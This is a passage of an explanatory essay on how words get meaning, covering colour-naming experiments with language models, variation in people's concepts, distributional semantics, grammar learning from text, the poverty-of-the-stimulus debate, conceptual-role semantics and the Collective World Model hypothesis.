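To test whether the models were only repeating English, Imel and Zaslavsky gave four of the better ones an artificial language. The prompt called the three numbers "features", didn't mention colour, and paired them with invented words such as "tovo" and "feglu". The first system assigned words to colours at random. In each round, a model was given some examples and named all 330 chips, and a sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. Xu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with people in 2013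 and found that random systems came to resemble real languages after 13 rounds. In *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression*, Imel, Culbertson and colleagues attribute this to a drive towards efficient compression.

All four models also moved towards efficient systems, mostly within about four rounds. Only Gemini 2.0 covered the range of complexity found in human languages, while the others ended up with simpler systems. When Imel and Zaslavsky shifted Gemini's final categories around the colour wheel, they became less efficient, so the categories' position mattered as well as their shape.

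They interpret this as a human-like bias towards efficiency. However, the models may still have recognised the numbers as colour codes. In another test, Gemini had to name circles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them. It struggled when the circles were described by pairs of numbers, and developed orderly categories only when it was given pictures. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that the web has plenty of text about colour codes and almost none about such circles. If so, the colour result partly reflects what people have written about colours, and is weaker evidence for a general bias.

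*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on pictures agree well with people on the names of typical colours but differ greatly on others. The models also gave the same colour different names on different objects. People do this too, calling hair "red" when they would call the same colour orange on a wall. The state in P(word | state) therefore has to include the object as well as its colour.

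### The same word, different concepts

So far, "dark" has meant the same set of shades to everyone except at the boundary. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) looked for larger differences between speakers. The researchers assigned each of 1,799 people one animal or one American politician and asked 36 questions, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each question appeared twice, and people gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they weren't guessing.

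A statistical model then grouped people who answered alike. It allowed for inconsistent answers and added a group only if the data justified it. Among about 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Ecologists have a method for estimating how many species they missed in a sample, and Marti and colleagues used it to estimate how many groups they had missed. They concluded that even common nouns have at least 10 to 30 variants in the population. The chance that two random people shared a variant ranged from 14% to 70%, depending on the animal. People typically expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave.

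In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged whether each animal had certain features, and the results gave similar numbers. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were split on whether seals are graceful.

Most of this variation probably concerns what people believe about penguins, not which birds they would call penguins. Two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale and still call the same birds penguins. In Marconi's terms, people probably differ more on the inferential side than on the referential side. The referential side varies too. Marti and colleagues cite the linguist William Labov, who found that people draw the boundary between cups and bowls in different places, especially for odd shapes. The number of variants is also only a rough estimate, because people's concepts may vary continuously and a longer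 list of questions might reveal more groups.

People evidently don't need identical concepts to communicate, and *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without them. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) treat language as a shared codebook whose entries have private contents. They give the example of a parlour game in which one player describes a picture and another, who can't see it, draws it. The drawing never matches the original, but it is usually good enough for a third player to guess what the picture showed.

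People need to agree on the distinctions that matter at the time, but they can differ on the rest without ever finding out. In the paint shop, suppose the customer's "dark" covers shades 1 to 4. If the assistant's "dark" covers shades 1 to 5, the assistant has one extra candidate to consider, which adds log₂(5/4), or about 0.32 bits, of uncertainty. If it covers only shades 1 to 3, the result can be worse, because the assistant will rule out the right paint whenever the customer wants shade 4. But if the only pots on the counter are shades 2 and 7, the assistant will pick the right one in either case.

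### From words back to the world

The pots on the counter are part of the context. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, separate what context contributes from the uncertainty that remains even with it. If S is the state the speaker wants to convey, W the words and C the context, then:

H(S | W) = H(S | W, C) + I(S; C | W)

The left-hand side is the listener's uncertainty after hearing the words alone. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains when the listener also knows the context, and the second is the uncertainty that the context removes. If the counter always holds one dark pot and one light pot, "dark" leaves 2 bits of uncertainty without the context and none with it, so the second term is 2 bits.

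Cheng and Cotterell prove that H(S | W) limits how well anyone, even a model trained on unlimited text, can recover the speaker's meaning from the words alone. They tested this on a game in which two people saw the same three colours and one described a target colour to the other, with messages such as "Darkish red". They kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener had chosen correctly. They gave the messages, without the three colours, to six language models, three of which had also been trained on images, and used a small network to predict the target colour from each model's internal states. They calculated that at most 70% of guesses could fall within a set distance of the target, and every model scored below that.

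The comparison with people is a little unfair, since people had to choose one of three colours while the models had to locate a colour in a continuous space. A test on Mandarin subtitles is more informative. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it clear, and about a fifth of the 904,996 lines had one missing. A simple rule of copying the pronoun if there was one and otherwise using "I" was right 85% of the time. The language models did little better, presumably because the missing information was on the screen.

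However, the ceiling applies to one utterance at a time. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as context, and a language model can read a lot of it. The information from two words is I(S; W₁) + I(S; W₂ | W₁), where the second term counts only what the second word adds. If each new description halved the remaining possibilities, 20 descriptions would narrow about a million states down to one. Real descriptions overlap, so it would take more than 20, but a long text can still rule out nearly all the states its first sentence allowed.

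Disagreement between speakers can help listeners tell shades apart. If everyone used "dark" for exactly shades 1 to 4, a hundred people calling a paint "dark" would convey no more than one person. But if 60% of speakers call shade 4 "dark" and 40% call shade 5 "dark", then out of a hundred independent speakers, about 60 will use the word for shade 4 and about 40 for shade 5, give or take 5. That difference is usually enough to distinguish the two shades, which one speaker's word could not do.

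So nobody can turn a word back into a unique percept, but many words together may determine a world model quite closely. They can't distinguish two states that speakers describe in the same words, with the same probabilities, in every situation. The calculation also depends on knowing P(word | state). The paint shop assistant learned it by looking at paints while people named them, but a text-only model would have to work it out from the words.

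## Grammar as connections among words

A text-only model can't watch people name paints, but its training text does preserve the order of their words. Word order on its own contains a surprising amount of grammar. Here is a corpus of six sentences:

- The dog chased the cat.
- The cat saw the dog.
- The girl saw the cat.
- The dog chased the girl.
- The girl heard the dog.
- The cat heard the girl.

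The table lists the immediate neighbours of each word, counting the start and end of a sentence as neighbours too.

| Word | Before it | After it |
|---|---|---|
| dog | the (4) | chased (2), end (2) |
| cat | the (4) | saw (1), heard (1), end (2) |
| girl | the (4) | saw (1), heard (1), end (2) |
| chased | dog (2) | the (2) |
| saw | cat (1), girl (1) | the (2) |
| heard | cat (1), girl (1) | the (2) |
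| the | start (6), chased (2), saw (2), heard (2) | dog (4), cat (4), girl (4) |

We can compare two words by treating their rows as lists of numbers, u and v, and calculating the cosine (u · v) / (|u| |v|). This is 1 if the words have the same neighbours in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. For "dog" and "cat" it is (4 × 4 + 2 × 2) / (√24 × √22), or 0.87. For "chased" and "saw" it is 0.58. It is 0 for any noun with any verb, and for "the" with any other word. The words therefore fall into nouns, verbs and "the", and replacing each word with a number would not change the result.

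The method also works on real speech. *Distributional Semantics* (Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2024) describes how Martin Redington, Nick Chater and Steven Finch applied it to 2.1 million words from transcripts of adults talking to children. For each of the 1,000 most common words, they counted how often each of 150 very common words appeared one or two places before or after it, which gave 600 numbers per word. Words with similar numbers formed recognisable classes, and the model could sort new words into nouns and verbs better than chance. It did less well with function words, such as "the" and "of", which is a slight weakness because these words express much of a sentence's grammar.

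### Predicting the next word

In *Finding Structure in Time*, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman (1990) showed that a network could find word classes without being given counts of neighbouring words. He generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29 and joined them into one stream. Each word was a string of 31 digits, all 0 except for a single 1, so no word resembled any other. The network received one word at a time, along with a copy of its previous internal state, and had to predict the next word.

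The network couldn't predict the exact next word, because many words can follow a phrase such as "the woman sees". But after six passes through the stream, its predictions closely matched how often each word came next, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92. Elman then averaged the network's internal states for each word and grouped the averages by similarity. The groups separated nouns from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and verbs that took an object from those that didn't. When he replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", without further training, "zog" took the same place among the other words as "man" had.

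The network's accurate predictions are better evidence of learning than the grouping is. As Elman acknowledged in a footnote, each internal state depends heavily on the preceding words, so the averages for two nouns could come out alike even in an untrained network. Elman had also built the classes into the corpus by using sentence templates, such as a human noun followed by an eating verb and a food noun. Several of these classes have more to do with meaning than with grammar, so the links among words carried information about both. The network received no information about what the classes referred to, and Elman suggested that a more realistic learner would also need information from the world.

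### Keys and cabinets

Links between adjacent words can't account for agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the noun beside the verb is "cabinet", which normally goes with "is". Looking further back doesn't solve the problem, because any fixed number of words will be too few for some sentences. The four words before the verb include "keys" in this sentence, but not in "The keys to the cabinet in the hall are on the table". With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are also 10¹⁶ possible four-word sequences, so most of the grammatical ones would never appear in training.

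Speakers treat "the keys to the cabinet in the hall" as one unit. Two rules are enough to describe it:

sentence → noun phrase + verb phrase

noun phrase → "the" + noun, or "the" + noun + preposition + noun phrase

The second rule can apply inside its own result, so the phrase can be any length. The verb agrees with the first noun in the phrase, however many others follow.

Questions depend on the same kind of structure. "The man who did read the book will leave" becomes "Will the man who did read the book leave?" Moving the first auxiliary verb instead would produce the ungrammatical "Did the man who read the book will leave?" Clauses can also sit inside one another, as in "The dogs that the cat chases bark", where the reader has to keep "dogs" in mind until "bark". *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* reports that people also find deep nesting difficult, but stay above chance where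 an older type of network fails completely.

Current language models are transformers, which aren't limited to a few neighbouring words. Millière and Buckner explain that a transformer repeatedly updates its representation of each token by mixing in information from other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. Information about "keys" can therefore reach the prediction of "are" directly. Models trained only on sentences where the subject is next to the verb can still get agreement right when many words separate the two. Erasing information about singular and plural from a model's internal states makes it worse at agreement, which is good evidence that the model uses this information.

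Transformers have had trouble with nesting, though. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes an experiment in which their accuracy fell sharply when a three-word phrase separated the inner subject from its verb. People generally do better on such sentences. In a later test, two models improved significantly when the prompt contained eight examples.

### Testing a model's grammar

A model that has learned the grammar of a language could still fail when asked whether a sentence is grammatical, because it may not have learned what "grammatical" means. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) cites research in which models did little better than chance on such questions and tended to answer yes, while the probabilities they assigned matched human judgements much better.

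Probabilities need careful handling too. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat the probability of a string of words s as a sum over every message m that the speaker might have intended:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

Here g is 1 if the speaker put the message into words correctly and 0 if they made a mistake, and the sum includes both cases. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 is about the moon emerging and one in 10 million is about several moons emerging. If speakers make a mistake 1% of the time and there are ten equally likely mistakes, "The moon emerge" has a probability of about 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a million. That makes it ten times as likely as the correct "The moons emerge", because people rarely talk about several moons. GPT-2, an older model, also assigned the incorrect sentence a higher probability. A fair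 test compares "The moon emerges" with "The moon emerge", because both express the same message. In this example, the correct version is about 1,000 times as likely.

Language models do well on tests of this kind. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) contains 128,321 such pairs in 101 languages, all testing agreement. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) reports that even small models average 95.8% across European languages, though it describes the test as fairly easy. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) reports that accuracy depends strongly on how much text in a language is on the web.

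*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder English test, built from constructions that linguists consider difficult to learn from examples. For instance, English speakers can say "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?", although nobody teaches them this. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on all nine types of sentence and above 95% on seven.

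### What Chomskyans dispute

In his poverty of the stimulus argument, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little evidence to learn grammar from examples alone, so they must be born with constraints specific to language. For example, fewer than 0.3% of the sentences they hear would show them which auxiliary to move in a question, yet they reliably learn to move the right one. The success of a model trained on trillions of words doesn't refute this argument, because the model gets far more language than a child hears.

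Yang and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on 10 to 50 million words of mostly transcribed speech, roughly what a child hears by the age of five. They removed the sentences that directly demonstrated the rules for questions and for reflexives such as "herself". Random guessing would score 50%.

| Construction | 10 million words | 50 million words | GPT-2, 40 GB of text |
|---|---|---|---|
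| Limits on "who" and "what" questions | 68% | 72% | 95% |
| Moving the right auxiliary | 56% | 54% | 79% |
| Reflexives | 53% | 65% | 78% |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 85% | 44% |

The text contains useful indirect evidence, but the small models barely learned to move the right auxiliary, which children do by about age four and a half. GPT-2 probably did badly on "wanna" because people seldom write it. Models that used only the previous four words failed to learn the constructions overall, even with 100 million words.

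In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) similarly conclude, from a wider set of experiments, that language models have neither refuted Chomsky's argument nor shown that innate grammar is necessary. The best model trained on 100 million words or fewer scored 86% on a standard test where individual people score about 90%, and most models went through their training text several times.

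Another objection is that language models can learn languages no human community would speak. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025) points out that models learn partly reversed languages about as easily as real ones. The hardest languages for the models were random shuffles, which would be hard for any learner. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) replies that every altered language in one of the main studies was harder for the model than English. It also cites an experiment in which people learned an "impossible" version of Italian about as well as the real one.

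This dispute is about whether models learn as people do. Even if Bowers and Mitchell are right about that, a learner can still acquire most of English grammar from text. The small text-only models are the best evidence for this, because the leading models no longer learn from text alone.

### Green ideas and gorping ducks

Chomsky's most famous example seems to favour the view that links between words supply grammar, while links between words and percepts supply meaning. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, but it describes nothing anyone could perceive. "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is just as senseless, but ungrammatical. People can therefore judge a sentence's form without imagining a scene that fits it. In the formula from Hu and colleagues, the first sentence has a very unlikely message but no mistake in how it is put into words. The example separates grammar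 from meaning in a speaker who already knows English, but leaves open whether a child can learn one without the other.

Children use grammar to learn what words mean. *Syntactic Bootstrapping* (Swanson and Lidz, 2026) describes an experiment in which adults watched silent videos of parents talking to children, with a beep wherever the parent had said a particular word. After six videos for each word, they guessed 45% of the nouns correctly but only 15% of the verbs. Whenever someone chases, someone else flees, so a child who hears a new verb while watching a chase can't tell from the scene which action it describes. The psychologist Lila Gleitman proposed that the child can work this out from the structure of the sentence.

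*Children use syntax to learn verb meanings* (Naigles, 1990) tested this on children aged about two. They watched a video of a duck pushing a bunny while both animals also moved their arms in circles. Some children heard "The duck is gorping the bunny" and others heard "The duck and the bunny are gorping." The two actions then appeared in separate videos, and a voice asked the children to find gorping. Those who had heard the first sentence looked more at the pushing, and those who had heard the second looked more at the arm movements.

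*Quantifying the syntactic bootstrapping effect in verb learning* (Cao and Lewis, 2021) combined 60 experiments covering 849 children and found a small effect, with performance about a quarter of a standard deviation above chance. The effect appeared only for sentences with an object, like "The duck is gorping the bunny", and there were some signs that null results had gone unpublished. Sentence structure is probably one of several clues children use to learn what verbs mean.

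A sentence can provide part of a verb's meaning. Swanson and Lidz report that preschool children who hear "Matt gorps that his grandmother is under the covers" infer that gorping happens in the mind. Someone who thinks that percepts fix meaning could say that in the earlier example, the sentence only helped the child link "gorp" to the sight of pushing. That explanation works for pushing but not for "think", because nobody can see thinking.

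The psychologist Steven Pinker proposed that children also use the meaning of what they see to work out grammar. A child who knows "dog" and "cat", and hears "The dog is chasing the cat" during a chase, can learn that English puts the doer before the verb. Counting which words appear next to each other would separate nouns from verbs but wouldn't show which noun names the doer. Text-only models show that a learner can acquire grammar without seeing any events, but seeing them may be one reason children need so much less language than the models do. Yang and colleagues cite research in which training models on meanings as well as sentences improved how they formed questions.

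### Words like "of" and "not"

Function words fit the division least well. "The roof of the house", "a cup of tea" and "the death of Socrates" share no visible relation, yet "of" contributes to each phrase's meaning. Articles contribute to meaning too. Hu and colleagues, for example, take "The moon emerges" to mean that there is exactly one moon and "A moon emerges" to mean that there is at least one.

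"Not" has a precise meaning but doesn't correspond to any percept. Suppose a world model tracks only whether the dog is outside, whether the gate is open and whether the light is on. It has 2³ = 8 possible states, and "The dog is outside" is true in four of them. Adding "not" selects the other four. "Not" works the same way in sentences about any subject, so a picture of an empty lawn couldn't capture its meaning.

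Links among words can be enough for grammar, provided they connect phrases across whole sentences and not just neighbouring words, so that part of the division holds. The claim that only percepts give words their meaning is much weaker. A better version would connect words to the states of a world model. This would cover both "dog", which helps to describe a state, and "not", which turns one set of states into another.

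## Meaning as relations among words

The relations among words that separate nouns from verbs also place "dog" closer to "cat" than to "building", which seems to reflect meaning more than grammar. The distributional hypothesis is the general claim that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings.

Zellig Harris in the United States and J. R. Firth in Britain usually get the credit for the idea that words get their meaning from their relations to other words. Firth wrote "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", which according to Language Log's *Back to Bacon* is now the implicit slogan of language-model research. But Brunila and LaViolette, in *What company do words keep?*, found that the two men held quite different theories. Harris studied linguistic forms alone and grouped them by how they were distributed. Firth's "company" also included the situation in which people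 speak. In *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930-1955*, he treated words as behaviour within a "context of situation" and wanted to drop the division between word and idea. A text-only model gets plenty of the linguistic context Harris studied, but much less of the situational context Firth included.

### From counts to angles

The method starts by counting how often words occur near each other. Suppose a small corpus gives these counts for four words and four possible neighbours, 400 pairs in all. The number after each arrow is a score explained below.

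| Word | "the" | "fur" | "vet" | "engine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 80 → 0 | 8 → 0.68 | 12 → 1.26 | 0 → 0 |
| cat | 80 → 0 | 12 → 1.26 | 8 → 0.68 | 0 → 0 |
| car | 80 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 20 → 1 |
| van | 80 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 20 → 1 |

The raw counts are misleading because "the" occurs near everything. The cosine between "dog" and "car" is 0.95, although "the" is the only neighbour they share. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often a word w and a neighbour c occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

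PMI(w, c) = log₂ [P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c))]

"Dog" and "vet" make up 12 of the 400 pairs, a probability of 0.03. "Dog" is in a quarter of the pairs and "vet" in a twentieth, so chance would give 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. The actual probability is 2.4 times as high, so the PMI is log₂ 2.4, or 1.26. For "the", the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. Pairs that never occur would score minus infinity, so researchers commonly replace all negative scores with 0. The cosine between "dog" and "car" is now 0, while "dog" and "cat" still score 0.83. Averaging PMI over all the pairs, weighted by their probabilities, gives the mutual information, the same measure as in the paint shop example, which is about 0.2 bits here.

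A real table has thousands of columns, so the next step is to compress it. A technique called singular value decomposition finds the strongest patterns in the table and discards the rest. In this example, the strongest pattern combines "fur" and "vet", and the next is "engine". If we keep only those two, "dog" and "cat" both become (1.37, 0), and "car" and "van" both become (0, 1). This erases the difference between "dog" and "cat", which is why real systems keep up to several hundred dimensions. But compression can also bring together words that share no neighbours. If one word occurred only near "fur" and another only near "vet", their vectors would now point in the same direction.

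Contreras Kallens and Christiansen describe an early system of this kind, latent semantic analysis, which counted the documents in which words appeared. In 1997 it correctly answered 64.4% of the synonym questions from an English test, about as many as non-native applicants to English-speaking universities. Instead of counting explicitly, Word2vec, from 2013, trained a small network to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word. Subtracting its vector for "man" from its vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", and adding the vectors for "Russia" and "river" gives one close to "Volga".

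The closeness of two word vectors is a crude measure of how the words' meanings are related. "Car" is associated with "street" but similar in meaning to "automobile", and the older systems did much worse on tests that separated association from similarity. "Hot" and "cold" also appear in much the same contexts, yet hot soup can't be cold, so the angle between two vectors isn't enough to determine which inferences are valid.

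### A vector for each use

Word2vec gives "sharp" one vector, whether the word describes a pain or a suit. A transformer also starts with a fixed vector for each token, but it then mixes in information from other words, as when it carries "keys" forward to "are", so each use of a word ends up with a different vector. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen give the example of "ape", which gets one vector when an ape is eating a banana and another when a fighter "went ape mode". The model can then use these vectors to work out what follows from a whole sentence, so it has a way to treat "the soup is hot" and "the soup is cold" as incompatible.

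Even fixed vectors contain a good deal of information about the world. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) averaged the fixed vectors of the words in each of 39,585 place names and trained a probe to predict latitude and longitude from the averages. Tested on places it had not seen, the probe accounted for 50% to 59% of the variation, compared with about 87% when it used the internal states of Llama-2, a language model from 2023. The clues were often indirect. For example, the vectors for names of eastern places were closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt", and the vectors for names of western places were closer to those for American universities such as "purdue".

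This falls far short of a map. Llama-2's advantage came mostly from putting places in the right country, and neither method was good at arranging places within a country. When Barenholtz left a continent out of the training data, every method did worse on it than guessing the average position. In a separate test, fixed vectors identified a story's emotion from twelve options 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing, even though the instructions for writing the stories banned the emotion's name and its synonyms.

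### Meaning as conceptual role

In *The distributional hypothesis*, Sahlgren (2008) argues that vectors of this kind fully account for linguistic meaning, given the assumptions of the distributional approach. He is right if linguistic meaning is whatever makes one word's use in text differ from another's, but Putnam would not call that the whole of meaning.

A more moderate view is that relations among words provide inferential meaning but don't settle what the words refer to. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) defends the slightly stronger view that a word's meaning comes from its conceptual role, which is how the concept it expresses relates to other concepts. It treats reference as an optional part of that role. The paper was a reply to Bender and Koller's argument about an octopus that learns words only by eavesdropping.

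Their first argument is that many meaningful terms don't refer to anything. "Justice" and "wit" have no discernible referent, and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one. San Francisco has no king, but people can still discuss where he would live. Two terms can also share a referent but differ in meaning. Frege's example was "the morning star" and "the evening star", which both refer to Venus.

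These cases show that a term can be meaningful without a referent, but they don't show that relations among words would be enough to give "dog" its meaning. Harnad could treat "perpetual motion machine" as he treats "zebra", since people can perceive both machines and motion.

The postage stamp example is harder for him. Piantadosi and Hill imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps bigger than a house, and stamps that intelligent ants make out of pheromones. Nobody has a detector that covers all of these. In each case, someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. When credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because "stamp" was already connected to "payment". A learner could pick up most of this from text, but to spot one of the ants' stamps in real life, it would also have to recognise paying and delivering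 when it saw them.

Piantadosi and Hill infer that finding out what a language model's words mean requires examining how its internal states relate to one another, because its training data and objective alone are not enough to tell. They expect text to preserve many of the right relations because human concepts produced it, much as the moon's movements are evidence of the gravity that produced them.

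The moderate view predicts that a text-only learner will be good at synonyms, entailments and explanations, but will need something besides text to find the dog in a room. Heilman's stroke patient had the opposite problem and could name objects but not draw inferences from words.

This view's most serious difficulty is deciding which relations count. If they all do, anyone who learns that some stamps are digital starts to mean something new by "stamp", and two people who disagree about stamps are talking about different things. The differences that Marti and colleagues found in people's concepts of penguins would also be differences in what those people mean by "penguin". One answer is that people can converse as long as their words have sufficiently similar roles, even if the roles aren't identical. This is plausible, but a single similarity score would treat a disagreement about the glue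 on stamps like a disagreement about whether stamps are used to pay for delivery, when only the second seems to be about what "stamp" means.

### The case of mathematics

Relations among words best account for the meaning of concepts that involve little perception. Piantadosi and Hill borrow the philosopher Ned Block's example of the equation f = ma, which relates force, mass and acceleration without exactly defining any of them. Most people can't say what mass ultimately is, but they can use the equation to work out that doubling the force on a trolley doubles its acceleration.

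They also discuss the logical symbol AND, which means what it does only because of how it combines with TRUE and FALSE. Suppose a system has two symbols, P and Q, and an operation ∗. P ∗ P gives P, and every other combination gives Q. If P is TRUE and Q is FALSE, ∗ is AND, but if P is FALSE and Q is TRUE, ∗ is OR. So the relations in this small system don't determine what its symbols mean, though further relations might, such as a rule that people assert only sentences marked TRUE.

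Sometimes adding more relations among words would not settle which word refers to which thing. The number i is a square root of −1, but so is −i, and exchanging the two throughout algebra leaves every true equation true. Mathematicians don't worry about which one is "really" i, because there seems to be nothing more to know. Exchanging "red" and "green" would matter, however, because a driver told to stop at a red light would stop at a green one.

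In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude, guided by the mathematician Levent Alpöge, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof after a computer had checked every step. Competence with relations can evidently go very far, but the proof doesn't show whether Claude's words refer to perceivable things, because it could be correct whether or not Claude's word "dog" refers to dogs.

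### What similarity leaves out

The psychologists Lake and Murphy (2020) had a different complaint in *Word meaning in minds and machines*. They accepted that language systems were fairly good models of which words people find similar, but thought the systems' words had too little connection to what people want, believe and perceive.

On their view, a word points to a concept, which is part of the speaker's knowledge of the world. In their example, Marjorie tells Todd that she can't come to a reception because of Fred, her dog. Todd can work out that someone has to feed Fred and let him out, although Marjorie mentions neither. At dinner, someone might see that a knife is dirty and say so, or want to butter some bread and ask for a butter knife. The listener has to find the right object and hand it over. A theory of word meaning should explain all of this, along with how people understand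 new phrases such as "apartment dog" and change their beliefs when told that dolphins are mammals.

This resembles the perceptual account, but Lake and Murphy don't think concepts must come before words. A child who calls a goat a cow may form the concept of a goat only after someone corrects them.

Piantadosi and Hill agree that text-only models lack much of this, but they reply that a missing part of a concept doesn't make the rest meaningless. People meant something by "water" before anyone knew it was H₂O, and the discovery added to a concept they already had. Similarly, pictures would add to what a text-only model means by "knife".

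The reply seems right about partial meaning, and Lake and Murphy's list shows how partial it is. A text-only model can infer that Fred needs feeding and explain what an apartment dog is, but it can't notice the dirty knife. Goals are a harder case, because adding a camera wouldn't make the model want anything. Piantadosi and Hill think language models probably plan what they write, at least implicitly, but planning a sentence about butter is different from wanting butter.

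### Language that only continues itself

In *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, Barenholtz also defends a far more radical view than his experiments require. He argues that words get their meaning by producing more language, mental images and coordinated action, not by pointing to the world. He asks readers to imagine clay tablets in an unknown script, and an algorithm that correctly predicts the right side of each tablet from the left. In his view, language models show that human language is self-predicting in the same way.

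In a talk at the Wolfram Institute, Elan Barenholtz used the word autogeneration to mean that the structure of a body of text contains the rules for continuing it. Autoregression is the process that applies those rules, adding each word based on the words so far. He thinks people produce language this way too. In Thoughtforms Life's *Discussion #1 with Elan Barenholtz*, he told the biologist Michael Levin that language "doesn't need a world model". On his account, when he sees Levin and says that he sees him, perception acts like a prompt, and language then continues by its own logic.

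The theory correctly predicts that text alone is enough to learn fluent language. It also predicts that human speech should show signs of the same process. Barenholtz points out, in a reply to readers of his newsletter, that people produce and understand sentences bit by bit and that less predictable words take more effort. Those findings fit equally well with the view that speakers predict words partly from a model of the world.

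Barenholtz's main argument is that if language depended on grounding, it would be extremely surprising for text to contain everything needed to continue it. But someone with enough old entries from a tide table could also work out next week's, and the table still describes the sea, because the moon and the sun produce its regularities. His own experiment suggests that language is similar, since the words that appear near place names could hardly predict longitude if they had nothing to do with where the places are.

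It is also unclear what counts as autogenerative under the theory. Barenholtz told Levin that transformers did badly on the Fibonacci numbers in simple experiments, and he attributed this to the sequence coming from an external rule. Yet each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, so the sequence contains everything needed to continue it.

Bishop and Cowley (2026) are sympathetic to Barenholtz's theory but reject the step from prediction to meaning. In *How Do I Know What to Say Next?*, they combine the theory with the linguist Roy Harris's view that people make meaning afresh each time they communicate. They argue that the predictive structure belongs to an archive, the traces left by past speech and writing. An algorithm could complete every tablet without the archaeologists learning what the symbols meant to the people who carved them.

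Bishop and Cowley also discuss Barenholtz's example "There is a chair in the living room". He holds that the sentence can prompt many responses, such as moving the chair or asking why it matters. But the listener might also go and look, and find no chair. The sentence would then be false, even though it continued the conversation well. According to Bishop and Cowley, Barenholtz's theory does allow language to produce imagery that people compare with what they perceive. If that comparison succeeds when there is a chair and fails when there isn't, the sentence describes the room after all.

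## Text as a record of its writers' world models

A tide table reflects the sea's movements because its numbers came from them. Ordinary text may reflect the world for a similar reason, since what its writers had seen, heard and done affected the words they chose. A learner that predicts those words well may therefore have to learn something about what the writers were describing.

*Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) illustrates this with an old example from AI research. Janet and Penny are buying a present for Jack. Janet wants to get him a top, but Penny tells her not to, because he already has one. In 2020, the language model GPT-3 continued the story with "He will get a top" and had Janet repeat that she would buy one. The continuation stayed on topic but made no sense. Newer models don't make this mistake. Andreas thinks the only really reliable way to continue a story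 may be to infer what situation the text describes, work out what could happen next and put that into words.

This gives a learner a reason to model the world, but it doesn't explain how the text came to contain enough information about the world. Taniguchi and colleagues proposed the Collective World Model hypothesis to explain that.

### From many observers to one text

Suppose one neighbour sees a dog on the lawn, another hears barking and a third finds the gate open. Neighbour k makes an observation xₖ, takes an action aₖ, such as going to the window, and forms an internal representation zₖ of the situation. The inference is q(zₖ | xₖ, aₖ), the probability of each possible representation given the observation and action.

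The neighbours can't compare their representations directly, so they need shared signs. Taniguchi and colleagues model how people settle on signs with a naming game for two players. Both players look at the same object, and the speaker proposes a name that suits their own representation of it. The listener accepts the name with this probability:

min(1, p(z | m′) / p(z | m))

Here z is the listener's representation of the object, m′ is the proposed name and m is the name the listener currently uses. Each p measures how strongly a name would lead the listener to expect z. If p is 0.2 for the proposed name and 0.8 for the current one, the listener accepts the proposed name one time in four. The listener always accepts a name that fits better than the current one. Afterwards, the listener adjusts their own understanding of the names, and the players swap roles.

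Neither player sees the other's representation or is told whether a name is right, but the game carries out a standard statistical procedure, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Over many rounds, the names settle into the pattern that a single observer would infer from both players' representations. In one version, the players had different senses, and information that only one of them could sense helped the other form categories.

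For a community of K people, the full model is:

p(m, z₁…z_K, x₁…x_K | a₁…a_K) = p(m) × Πₖ p(zₖ | m, aₖ) p(xₖ | zₖ, aₖ)

The message m can now be a whole sentence, and p(m) is its overall probability. Πₖ multiplies the terms for all K people. For each person, p(zₖ | m, aₖ) gives the representations that the message would lead them to form, and p(xₖ | zₖ, aₖ) gives the observations they would then expect. The community finds a message that suits its experience by working in the other direction, from observations to representations, and then to a message through q(m | z₁…z_K).

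Taniguchi and colleagues propose that language develops in a way that reduces the "collective free energy":

F = D[q(m | z₁…z_K) ‖ p(m)] + Σₖ { E[−log p(xₖ | zₖ, aₖ)] + D[q(zₖ | xₖ, aₖ) ‖ p(zₖ | m, aₖ)] }

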